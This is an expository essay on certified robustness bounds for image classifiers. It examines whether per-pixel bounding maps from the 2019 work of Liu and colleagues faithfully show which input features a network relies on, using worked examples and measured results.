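# Do the certified bounds of robust neural networks show which input features matter?

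## What certified bounds are and what is claimed for them

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that a neural network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a particular one. Researchers developed these proofs because small, deliberate changes to a picture can mislead image classifiers, and mostly use them to measure how well a classifier withstands attack. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) used them another way, giving every pixel its own bound and drawing the bounds as an image. The images looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed recognisable shapes for networks trained to resist attack, and they concluded that robust networks are more interpretable. This conclusion does not distinguish whether people can read such an image from whether the image accurately shows what the network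 uses.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as its input features and returns a score for every class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible images where the margin is zero and the decision changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this boundary runs very close to ordinary pictures. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, the network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich, after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

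A picture of two pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a network must tell a "7" from a "1" by the brightness of an upper and a lower pixel, and its margin in favour of "7" is

margin = 3 × upper + lower − 2.

A picture with upper pixel 0.8 and lower pixel 0.4 has a margin of 0.8, so the decision is "7". Darkening both pixels by 0.21 lowers the margin to −0.04 and changes the decision to "1". The darkened picture is an adversarial example, although the change is easy to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that in a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, moving every feature by epsilon in the worst direction changes the score by epsilon × m × n. Real pictures have many more pixels, so an attacker can change the score a lot by changing each pixel only slightly.

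### Uniform and non-uniform bounds

For the two-pixel picture, we can calculate exactly how much change the decision withstands. If each pixel may move by up to epsilon, the margin can fall by at most 4 × epsilon, so the decision stays "7" for every epsilon below 0.2. This is a uniform bound, meaning that it has the same width for every pixel, so the region it covers is a square. The guarantee holds for all the infinitely many pictures in that square, whatever method an attacker uses, but it doesn't cover pictures outside the square.

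A non-uniform bound gives each pixel j its own width, epsilon_j. The margin can fall by at most three times the upper pixel's width plus the lower pixel's width, so any pair of widths that keeps this sum below 0.8 is safe. Widths of 0.13 for the upper pixel and 0.39 for the lower one satisfy this, and they turn the square into a rectangle with about a quarter more area. The widths look like an explanation because the upper pixel has three times the weight of the lower one and a third of its width.

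Other rectangles would pass too (0.2 and 0.19, for instance), so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Liu and colleagues look for the region with the largest volume, meaning the largest product of widths. For a picture with hundreds of pixels, the region is a box with one interval per pixel, called the certified box. The interval widths drawn as an image are called the bounding map.

Input gradients and attributions are two older tools that do a similar job. The input gradient is the rate at which a class score changes as each feature changes. In the example, the corresponding rates for the margin are 3 and 1. A gradient describes vanishingly small changes at a single point, whereas a certified box covers a region of definite size in which all the pixels may change at once. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to a decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026),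 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, for example about what a picture should be compared with. They cite a test of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who reads a bounding map as an explanation likewise assumes that a narrow interval marks an important pixel.

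### Three ways to train a network

Standard training adjusts a network's weights until its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are, is small on the training pictures. The loss is computed only on the unaltered pictures, so training does not directly push the decision boundary away from them.

Adversarial training trains a network on altered pictures, which an attack generates anew as training proceeds. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the permitted region. With an early, simpler version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But an attack may miss the worst picture in the region, so Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*,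 describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks resist attacks well in practice, but they carry no guarantee and sometimes fail against a stronger attack. All the networks that Liu and colleagues call "robust" were trained this way.

Certified training uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region changes the decision. During training, the verifier computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the region, and the training procedure lowers that bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that certifiably trained networks are generally far less accurate than standard ones on unaltered pictures. They also found that progress has stalled for larger regions, where older methods still match newer ones.

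### How a verifier proves a bound

Proving even simple properties of a network is an NP-complete problem, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so the time needed for an exact answer can rise steeply as networks grow. Verifiers therefore often work with a relaxation, a simpler over-estimate of the outputs a network can produce. If no output in the over-estimate changes the decision, the proof is complete.

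The simplest relaxation passes intervals through the network. Each pixel starts with a lowest and a highest value. A linear layer forms weighted sums, and the verifier computes the smallest and largest value each sum could take. Many networks then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each interval. The verifier continues this way up to the class scores. The proof succeeds if the chosen class's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

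Interval arithmetic takes little computation, but it discards the relations between values. Suppose two units both carry the brightness of one pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues give a small network in which the winning class always leads its rival by at least 0.3. The decision is safe, but the proof fails because the intervals allow the rival to lead by 0.6.

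Linear limits keep more of the relations. The verifier encloses each unit's output between two linear functions, which it can trace back to the pixels. Linear layers and ReLUs whose input stays on one side of zero cause no loss. If the input can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, Liu and colleagues place the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the lower one through the origin and the upper one raised by −ul/(u − l). For an input between −1 and 1, the lines are x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and the strip between them contains values the ReLU never produces. Neither method always gives the tighter limit, so Liu and colleagues compute both at every layer and keep the better one.

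To find the widths, they follow the gradient of these limits with respect to every epsilon_j, enlarging the box as far as the proof seems to allow. If the proof fails at the end, they shrink all the widths by one per cent at a time until it holds.

The best verifiers are still based on linear relaxation (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). The strongest entry in this year's international competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines it with branch-and-bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem.

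A verifier can fail to prove a bound even when the region contains no adversarial example. In a bounding map, a pixel can therefore have a narrow interval because the decision depends on it, or because the relaxation is loose where that pixel is involved. The looseness also differs between networks. Mao and colleagues found that training with interval bounds makes those bounds much tighter, while other training methods barely tighten them. Differences between two networks' maps therefore partly reflect how well the relaxation fits each network.

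### The claim of 2019

Liu and colleagues trained two networks to tell a handwritten "1" from a handwritten "7", one in the standard way and one adversarially. The standard network's bounding maps were noisy. In the adversarially trained network's maps, the intervals were narrow near the top, where a "7" has a horizontal stroke and a "1" has none, and wide along the vertical stroke that the two digits share. People tell the digits apart by the horizontal stroke, and the researchers inferred that the network also "puts more weight on these features". They then claimed more generally that "robust models are more interpretable". In their conclusion, they also inferred that a robust model "relies on fewer features", because some pixels of such networks have very wide intervals.

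Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the weights of their adversarially trained network as "significantly more localized and interpretable", and other researchers made a similar claim about input gradients a year before the bounding maps appeared.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) make a different but similar-sounding claim in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They certify that a stated number of the top-ranked pixels in an explanation stay at the top when someone perturbs the picture. This guarantee covers only the explanation's stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

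### Legible and faithful explanations

Calling an explanation "interpretable" can mean that it is legible (people can recognise something in it and make sense of it) or that it is faithful (it correctly reports what the decision depends on). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw nearly the same distinction, between "plausibility" and "faithfulness", and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

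An explanation can be easy to read without being faithful to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of explanation with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network. The outlines looked strikingly like some of the explanations. A verifier computes a bounding map from the network's weights, but that alone does not make the map faithful. Guided backpropagation, which traces a score back through the layers and drops the negative contributions, also uses the weights, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones.

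A correct account of how a classifier uses its input can also be hard for people to recognize. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell "3" from "7". Its weights completely describe how it uses each pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the signs of the weights confirmed that the description is correct, raising the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet an image of those signs is "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having to do with 3s and 7s.

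Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a heatmap may closely match a tumour in a medical image even though changing that area barely affects the prediction. In their tests on breast scans, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases. They then removed image patches in the order that each method ranked them and tracked the network's confidence, where a lower score means a more faithful ranking. The scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for a random order, so methods that agreed on the lesion differed considerably in faithfulness.

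With this distinction the claim of 2019 comes apart into three, and each calls for its own evidence:

- The bounding maps of robust networks are more legible. People can judge this by looking, and researchers can measure how well the maps match the outlines of objects.
- The maps are more faithful. To test this, one has to change the pixels that a map marks as important, or build a task in which the right answer is known beforehand.
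- The network itself relies on fewer features, or on more sensible ones. This concerns the network, and it would be true or false even if nobody had drawn a map.

The example of "1" and "7" is most relevant to legibility. It shows that the map of one adversarially trained network agrees with the way people tell the digits apart. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that such human judgement measures plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how a model reached its decision would not need an explanation. The third part of the claim is also ambiguous, because "fewer" and "more sensible" can conflict. For example, a network that recognises a disease by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan relies on very few pixels, but they are not sensible ones to rely on.

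## When the width of a bound measures a feature's importance

A bounding map explains a decision only if the width of a pixel's bound depends on how much the pixel matters to that decision. For a linear classifier it does, and the relation can be worked out by hand. In deeper networks the relation is weaker, and it fails when features can replace one another, act together, or vary by very different amounts, or when the proof is loose.

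### The largest box for a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues choose the widths by solving one optimisation problem:

maximise log epsilon_1 + log epsilon_2 + … + log epsilon_n, while the margin stays positive everywhere in the box.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the solution is the box with the largest volume. Liu and colleagues use logarithms to make the computation more stable. They use a numerical optimiser and do not write out a solution, but a short calculation gives one for a linear classifier.

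Let m be the margin at the picture, and let w_j be the rate at which the margin changes with feature j. The margin is lowest at a corner of the box, where every feature has moved by its full width in the harmful direction. At that corner it equals

m − (|w_1| × epsilon_1 + … + |w_n| × epsilon_n).

The margin therefore acts as a budget, and each unit of width for feature j costs |w_j|. Under a fixed budget, a product is largest when every factor receives the same amount of spending. Each of the n features gets m/n, and so

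epsilon_j = m / (n × |w_j|).

Apart from a factor that all pixels share, the map is the reciprocal of the gradient's size. It therefore ranks the pixels' importance exactly as the gradient's size does and adds no information. It also loses the gradient's sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel helps or harms the predicted class.

For example, suppose three features have weights 4, 1 and 0.1, and the margin is 1.2. A uniform box can have a width of at most 1.2/5.1, or 0.235, and the first feature then uses 0.94 of the 1.2 margin. In the largest box, each feature uses 0.4. The last column of the table shows the result when no width may exceed 1.

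| | Weight | Uniform box | Largest box | Largest box, widths capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 0.235 | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.235 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Feature 3 | 0.1 | 0.235 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | | 0.235 | 0.543 | 0.423 |
| Ratio to uniform width | | 1 | 2.31 | 1.80 |

Liu and colleagues summarise their maps by the ratio in the last row, and they find higher ratios for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. For a linear classifier, we can work out what this ratio measures from the formula for the widths. If A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the |w_j|, the uniform width is m/(nA) and the geometric mean of the separate widths is m/(nG). The margin m cancels, so the ratio is A/G (here 1.7/0.737). It equals 1 if all the weights have the same size and grows as they become more uneven, but it doesn't measure how far away the decision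 boundary is.

The ratio also depends heavily on the features that matter least. If we lower the third weight from 0.1 to 0.001, the uniform width rises only from 0.235 to 0.240, but the ratio rises from 2.31 to 10.5. If the weight were zero, the box would be infinitely wide. The problem Liu and colleagues pose allows this, whereas Mao and colleagues define their regions to contain only valid inputs. Capping the widths removes the infinities but also changes the other widths, because the unused part of the capped feature's share goes to the other features.

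The margin is split equally because we chose to maximise volume, and other aims would give different maps of the same classifier. Maximising the smallest width gives the uniform box. Maximising the sum of the widths would give the whole margin to the feature that needs the least margin per unit of width, so that its width would be 12 and the other two widths zero. Volume is a sensible compromise between these extremes, but there is no agreed measure for regions that extend further in some directions than in others. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) calls finding a general measure "an important but challenging problem".

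*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) adds a condition to the volume objective. The region must contain the best uniform region, so that no direction loses protection when another gains it. This is reasonable for a guarantee and would prevent very lopsided boxes, but it can make the region useless as an explanation. The best uniform box of a linear classifier already uses the whole margin, so if no weight is zero, the only safe box that contains it is that box itself. Every pixel would then have the same width, and the map would not show which pixels matter more.

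Liu and colleagues also point out that, in the linear case, the largest box has the same shape for every input. In the formula, the picture affects only m, which scales all the widths together. A width therefore measures what a change to a pixel would do, whereas many attribution methods try to estimate how much the pixel's present brightness has contributed to the score. This is partly an advantage for telling "1" from "7", because the absence of a horizontal stroke is evidence for a "1", yet a contribution computed as weight times brightness would be zero for the black pixels where the stroke is missing. But it also means that a map with a recognisable shape may show a property of the classifier that has little to do with the particular picture.

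### What a box adds to a gradient

In a network with hidden layers the margin is no longer a weighted sum of the features, but a similar condition still holds at the optimum. Write g for the certified margin, meaning the lowest score the verifier allows for the predicted class minus the highest it allows for the closest rival. Suppose that only one rival limits the box and that g changes smoothly with the widths. Widening any interval by one per cent adds the same amount to the logarithm of the volume. If this cost less certified margin for one feature than for another, a small exchange between the two would enlarge the box, so at the optimum the cost must be equal. In symbols,

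epsilon_j × |∂g/∂epsilon_j| is the same for every feature j.

Liu and colleagues do not state this equal-share condition, but it follows from applying Lagrange multipliers to their optimization problem. For a linear classifier, the common value is m/n. When several rivals limit the box at once, the condition uses a weighted sum of their sensitivities instead of a single sensitivity.

A narrow interval thus still marks a sensitive feature. The sensitivity belongs to the whole box, however, and this can make the map more informative than a gradient. Consider two features that are both 0 at the input and a network whose margin is

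0.6 − 5 × ReLU(x1 − 0.1) − x2.

At the input, small changes in x1 have no effect, so the gradient for x1 is zero and only x2 appears to matter. Once x1 exceeds 0.1, however, the margin falls five times as fast with x1 as with x2. The largest box has widths of 0.11 for x1 and 0.55 for x2. These widths satisfy the equal-share condition (5 × 0.11 = 1 × 0.55), and the map ranks x1 as the more sensitive feature. The map is a better guide than the gradient to which changes of visible size would endanger the decision.

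A uniform bound cannot show which features matter, because it has the same width for every feature. Eiras and colleagues explain that a uniform region can grow only until it meets the nearest part of the decision boundary, so we learn little from its size about where the boundary lies in other directions. If each feature has its own width, the region can keep growing in directions where the boundary is farther away.

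The intervals of Liu and colleagues are still symmetric around the picture, so the side with less room limits the width on both. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, give each feature separate widths below and above its value. Their simplest example has a single feature between 0 and 1, a decision that changes at 0.5, and an input at 0.3. The symmetric interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, while the asymmetric one runs from 0 to 0.5. The difference between the two widths also restores the sign of a feature's influence. If a pixel has more room to brighten than to darken, Li and colleagues infer that the feature's presence supports the predicted class.

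They add that such an explanation has high fidelity "by design", because it comes from how the network itself behaves when the input changes. But the largest box describes only one of many ways the input can safely change, and the choice among them can be arbitrary.

### Features that can replace each other

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever the larger of two features, each between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5. At the input (1, 1), either feature alone is enough. A box is safe as long as at least one feature stays above 0.5, so one width must stay below 0.5 and the other has no limit. Without a cap on the widths, there is no largest box. If no width may exceed 1, two boxes tie for the largest volume, with widths of about (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and a different feature looks irrelevant in each.

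Small changes to the input decide which of the two appears. At (1, 0.9), the best box that relies on the first feature has widths of 0.5 and 1, and the best box that relies on the second has widths of 1 and 0.4. The first box is larger, so the second feature gets the wide interval. At (0.9, 1), the first feature gets it instead, although the classifier treats the two features identically. Using separate widths below and above each input value does not help, because at (1, 1) both features can only decrease.

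The trouble arises from how the classifier combines the features, so two pixels can carry the same information without causing it. For example, a classifier that compares the average of the two features with 0.5 is linear, and at (1, 1) its largest box has a width of 0.5 for both. The map fails only if one feature can substitute for another. Networks can easily compute a function that allows this, such as the maximum of x1 and x2, which equals x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1).

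Liu and colleagues could reply that neither box is wrong. The box with widths of 0.5 and 1 proves that holding the first feature above 0.5 guarantees the decision whatever the second one does. This is useful to know, but it shows which features are sufficient, and there can be several correct answers to that. Testing one feature at a time does not solve the problem either. Each feature could fall to 0 without changing the decision as long as the other stayed at 1, so both would look irrelevant.

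A better fix is to compute several boxes from different starting widths and compare them. A pixel whose bound is narrow in every box is probably hard to replace, while one whose bound is narrow in only some boxes has a substitute. This multiplies the computing time, and no fixed number of boxes is guaranteed to reveal all the alternatives. Liu and colleagues' method returns a single box because it starts from one set of widths and follows the gradient.

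Redundancy weakens their inference that a robust network "relies on fewer features". A wide interval proves that the decision tolerates large changes in one pixel as long as the other pixels stay within their own intervals. It doesn't show what would happen if the other pixels went outside those intervals. In the example, the classifier uses two features, but each map shows only one.

### Features that matter together

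The sides of a certified box are parallel to the feature axes, so the box includes every combination of changes within its widths. Many decisions, however, depend on how features change together. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if two neighbouring pixels differ by less than 0.2, and both have brightness 0.5. The two widths must add up to less than 0.2, so the largest box gives each pixel about 0.1, and the decision looks sensitive to both. Yet the two pixels could go from black to white together without changing the decision. A pair of widths can't show that the decision depends only on the difference between the pixels.

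Liu and colleagues recognised the limitation and proposed what they call oblique bounds as future work. The region would then contain all points

x + A(epsilon ⊙ v), with every entry of v between −1 and 1,

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one and A is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the box. Each width now belongs to a direction that may mix all the pixels. In the example, one axis would represent the common brightness and the other the difference. The width along the difference is about 0.14, and along the common brightness it is limited only by black and white. Liu and colleagues expected the entries of A to reveal correlations between features.

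For a linear classifier, the rotation could align one axis with the weight vector, and moving along any other axis would then not change the margin. All the information would be in that one direction, including the relative signs that an ordinary bounding map loses. But the volume would again be infinite, so oblique bounds need a cap even more than ordinary ones.

*RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a working version. It certifies rotated ellipsoids using randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's prediction with its average over many noisy copies of the picture. Finding the best rotation for every picture would take a great deal of computation, so the method takes the axes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it classified 48%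 of pictures correctly with a guarantee up to a distance of 0.5, compared with 43% for ellipsoids aligned with the pixels. The time per picture rose from 7.65 to 19.1 seconds. Each rotation matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so it has more than nine million entries.

This strengthens the guarantee only modestly and has considerable drawbacks. Using it as an explanation would raise two further difficulties. First, the ellipsoid belongs to the smoothed classifier, and the shape of the noise differs from picture to picture, so the ellipsoid's axes do not directly describe the original network. Second, a rotated region no longer has one width per pixel. It has thousands of directions, each a pattern over the whole picture, and someone would have to select a few to look at. A more faithful description of how pixels interact may therefore be harder to read. Li and colleagues, who also keep their boxes parallel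 to the axes, likewise leave the correlations between pixels to later research.

### Units and pixels that never change

A width has the same unit as its feature, so the ranking of features by width, which people read as importance, depends on the choice of units. Suppose a loan-approval model tolerates a change of 5 in income, measured in thousands of dollars, and of 10 in age, measured in years. Income has the narrower interval. If we measure income in dollars instead, its width becomes 5,000 and age has the narrower interval. The same box is still the largest, because changing the units multiplies every box's volume by the same number.

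Comparing widths can mislead even for pictures, where all features share a unit, because some pixels vary much more than others. A pixel in the middle of a handwritten digit may be black or white, while one in the corner is almost always black. A natural fix is to divide each width by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies in the data. For a linear classifier, the result is the reciprocal of a familiar measure of importance in statistics, the weight's size times the standard deviation. A pixel that never changes then has an infinite width and counts as unimportant, which is reasonable if we want to explain decisions on ordinary pictures.

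Without this correction, a bounding map includes reactions to pictures that never occur. These reactions may account for some of the noise in the maps of standard networks. In a fully connected network, each update to the weight between a pixel and a hidden unit is proportional to the pixel's value. If a group of pixels is black in every training picture, their weights into the same unit receive identical updates, so the random differences between their starting values survive training (unless it includes a penalty that shrinks the weights). Adversarial training changes these pixels, so it discourages the network from reacting to them. This could explain some of the contrast between noisy and clean maps. The maps would then correctly show a real difference between the networks, but that difference would not help explain how either network recognises digits.

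Directions in which the data hardly vary can account for most of the volume of a certified region. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a classifier that first reduces each picture to its principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and discards the rest. Changes in the discarded directions then have no effect, and the certified regions are many orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of competing methods. The paper also constructs adversarial examples for unprotected classifiers entirely out of directions in which the data hardly vary. The importance of these directions therefore depends on the purpose, since an attacker can exploit them even though they play little part in decisions on ordinary pictures.

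Another fix is to fit the permitted changes to the data from the start. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) does this in training, varying the size of the perturbations between features according to the data. A bounding map could do the same, but it would then depend on someone's judgment of which changes are realistic.

### Loose proofs

The equal-share condition holds for the verifier's estimate of the margin, so a loose relaxation can change the ranking of the features.

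Mao and colleagues prove a formula for networks without ReLUs that shows how this happens. An exact calculation of how far an output can move multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers and then takes absolute values. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute values in each layer before multiplying, so positive and negative paths from a feature to the output add up even when they would cancel in the exact calculation.

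Certified bounds can rank two features in the wrong order even in a small network. Suppose one hidden unit computes x1 + x2, another computes x1, and the margin is 1.2 plus the first unit minus the second. The x1 terms cancel, so the margin is 1.2 + x2. Under interval arithmetic, however, the lower bound on the margin falls by 2 per unit of width for x1 and by 1 per unit of width for x2. The largest certified box at the input (0, 0) therefore has widths of 0.3 for x1 and 0.6 for x2, which makes x1 look twice as important as x2 even though only x2 affects the margin.

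Linear limits avoid this error but introduce others. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny networks. In the first, a single ReLU receives the difference between two features. Interval arithmetic finds the exact range of the output, while the linear limits wrongly include negative values. The second network adds a ReLU that receives the same difference with the opposite sign. Here the linear limits are exact, and interval arithmetic gives a range twice as wide as the true one. The better of the two results is exact in both cases. Errors remain in larger networks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits become looser for deeper networks and wider boxes.

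The remaining errors can be large. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) used a tighter relaxation to raise the share of images proven robust from 0% to 86.67% on one handwritten-digit network, at a uniform width of 0.01. The network was the same, so the whole difference came from the verifier. A bounding map drawn with the weaker method would have shown much smaller widths, and possibly a different pattern.

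A better relaxation of the same kind may not be enough. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best results that a large class of relaxations can achieve. The gap between what these relaxations could prove and what PGD attacks could break was not much smaller than before, both for robust networks and for networks with standard training.

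Exact verification would remove the problem, but in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the network's size, according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026). Even tighter relaxations can be slow. In the study of second-order cone relaxations, one of the tightest methods took an average of 329 minutes per picture. The study's own method took 0.31 minutes but proved fewer pictures safe. The search for a largest box runs the verifier at every step, so such times would add up quickly.

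Adversarial attacks can check whether an interval had to be narrow, using less computation. One can widen a single pixel's interval slightly, leave the others as they are, and search the enlarged box for an adversarial example. If the attack finds one, the wider interval could not have been certified with the others fixed. If it finds none, the interval may be narrow only because the relaxation is loose, or the attack may have missed an example. Repeating this for the narrowest intervals would show which parts of a map to trust.

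Looseness matters most when comparing the maps of differently trained networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes adversarially trained networks as difficult to verify, so a certifiably trained network could have wider and cleaner intervals even if both depended on the same pixels. This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training hardly tightens interval bounds. The adversarially trained networks also have larger boxes, which make the limits looser, so the true difference in width may be greater than the measured one. But Mao and colleagues measured only interval bounds when they compared the training methods, and the 2019 maps also rely on linear limits, so the contrast in the maps' patterns could still come partly from the relaxation.

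## Measured maps of per-pixel bounds

Since 2019, several groups have measured per-pixel bounds on real image classifiers. They have again found noisy maps for standard networks and clear maps for robust ones, but for some adversarially trained networks the clear map is almost the same for every image. The noisy maps of standard networks still contain enough information to guide an attack.

### Searching for the largest box

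Liu and colleagues needed one width for every pixel, or 784 for a handwritten digit. To find a uniform bound, a program can try larger and smaller values of a single number. With hundreds of widths, it needs a way to compute the direction in which to change them. The parallel lines around each activation make this possible because a simple formula gives their position, so the result of the proof has a gradient with respect to every width. The lines' common slope also saves memory, because the program carries one list of matrices through the network, whereas CROWN, a closely related verifier, needs four.

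Let v_k be the certified lead over rival class k, meaning the lowest score the verifier allows for the predicted class minus the highest it allows for class k, less a tiny safety constant. The box is safe if no v_k is negative. The augmented Lagrangian method turns these conditions into penalties and minimises

−(log epsilon_1 + … + log epsilon_n) + Σ_k [λ_k (v_k − y_k) + (ρ/2)(v_k − y_k)²],

where y_k = max(0, v_k + λ_k/ρ) absorbs any surplus lead. All the λ_k start at zero. A rival then costs nothing while the lead over it is positive, and ρ/2 times the squared shortfall once the lead turns negative. After each round of gradient steps, the program adds ρ(v_k − y_k) to λ_k, which makes the same violation more expensive in the next round. Because these prices build up, ρ itself can stay moderate, and this keeps the computation stable.

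The final shrinking multiplies all the widths by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the pixels. Any distortion of the ranking must come from the relaxation or the search.

### Box sizes for standard and adversarially trained networks

Liu and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). All their networks were fully connected, so each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1. For adversarial training, PGD took 20 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or 5% of that range. The table gives averages over the test pictures, with the size of a non-uniform box measured as the geometric mean of its per-pixel bounds.

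| Pictures | Units in each of three hidden layers | Training | Accuracy | Uniform width | Non-uniform width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | standard | 99.2% | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.183 |
| MNIST | 100 | adversarial | 98.1% | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.425 |
| MNIST | 300 | standard | 98.0% | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.133 |
| MNIST | 300 | adversarial | 98.9% | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.769 |
| MNIST | 500 | standard | 98.5% | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.129 |
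| MNIST | 500 | adversarial | 98.8% | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.677 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | standard | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.468 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | standard | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.273 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.204 |

Adversarial training raised the ratio in every pair. With 784 pixels, even a ratio as small as 1.133 multiplies the volume of the box by more than 10^42.

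The boxes are still small in absolute terms. In the adversarially trained MNIST network with 300 units per layer, the uniform width is about half the PGD attack distance used in training. On SVHN, both uniform widths are below 0.0078, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit picture, so a uniform box of average size contains no other 8-bit picture.

The ratio also depends strongly on the data. The standard SVHN network has a higher ratio than any of the adversarially trained MNIST networks, so a high ratio alone does not indicate robust training. The size of the effect on Fashion-MNIST is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give ratios of 1.305 and 2.543 in their conference slides, instead of 1.052 and 1.468, although the direction of the effect is the same.

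For one randomly chosen digit, they plotted the distribution of widths over the pixels. Some widths in the adversarially trained network reached 0.4, four times the distance used in training, while the geometric mean was 0.146. The standard network's mean for the same digit was 0.045. They inferred from this long tail of very wide intervals that robust networks rely on fewer features. In the slides, they equate very large bounds with "Features dropped", which ignores redundancy between pixels.

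### The maps for "1" and "7"

The claim about interpretability rests on maps from simpler networks than those in the table. Liu and colleagues trained each of these networks on only two digits, with three hidden layers of 100 units. The main example is "1" against "7", and the appendix adds "3" against "8" and "1" against "2". In a two-class network, the box has to exclude only one other digit, so the map shows only what separates the two. In a ten-class network, the box has to exclude nine other digits at once, so the map mixes the pixels that matter for each of them. A horizontal stroke is therefore easier to find in a two-class map than it would be in the map of an ordinary digit classifier.

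They judged the maps by eye. They did not measure how well the narrow intervals match the strokes, or ask for judgments from people who did not know which network each map came from.

The maps' brightness scale may also have favoured the adversarially trained networks. Each pixel's brightness is 1 − 5 × epsilon_j for every network. A width of 0.035, typical of the standard ten-class MNIST networks, gives a brightness of 0.825, and a width of 0.14 gives 0.30. If the standard two-class networks have similar widths, their maps use only a narrow range of light greys. A common scale lets the reader compare box sizes across networks, but it can hide a faint pattern. Scaling each map to its own range would have tested legibility more fairly.

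The maps for a "1" and a "7" in the same network also look much alike, as Liu and colleagues point out. This makes sense if both decisions depend on whether the horizontal stroke is present, but it means that two opposite decisions have nearly the same explanation.

### How much the maps differ between pictures

To measure this likeness, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the widths for every pair of test pictures, which equals 1 when two maps differ only in scale. For the MNIST networks with 300 units per layer, the mean was 0.9774 with standard training and 0.9964 with adversarial training, and the lowest values were 0.5038 and 0.9104. The other MNIST networks and the SVHN networks changed in the same direction. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean fell slightly, from 0.9805 to 0.9752, although the lowest value rose from 0.5652 to 0.7166.

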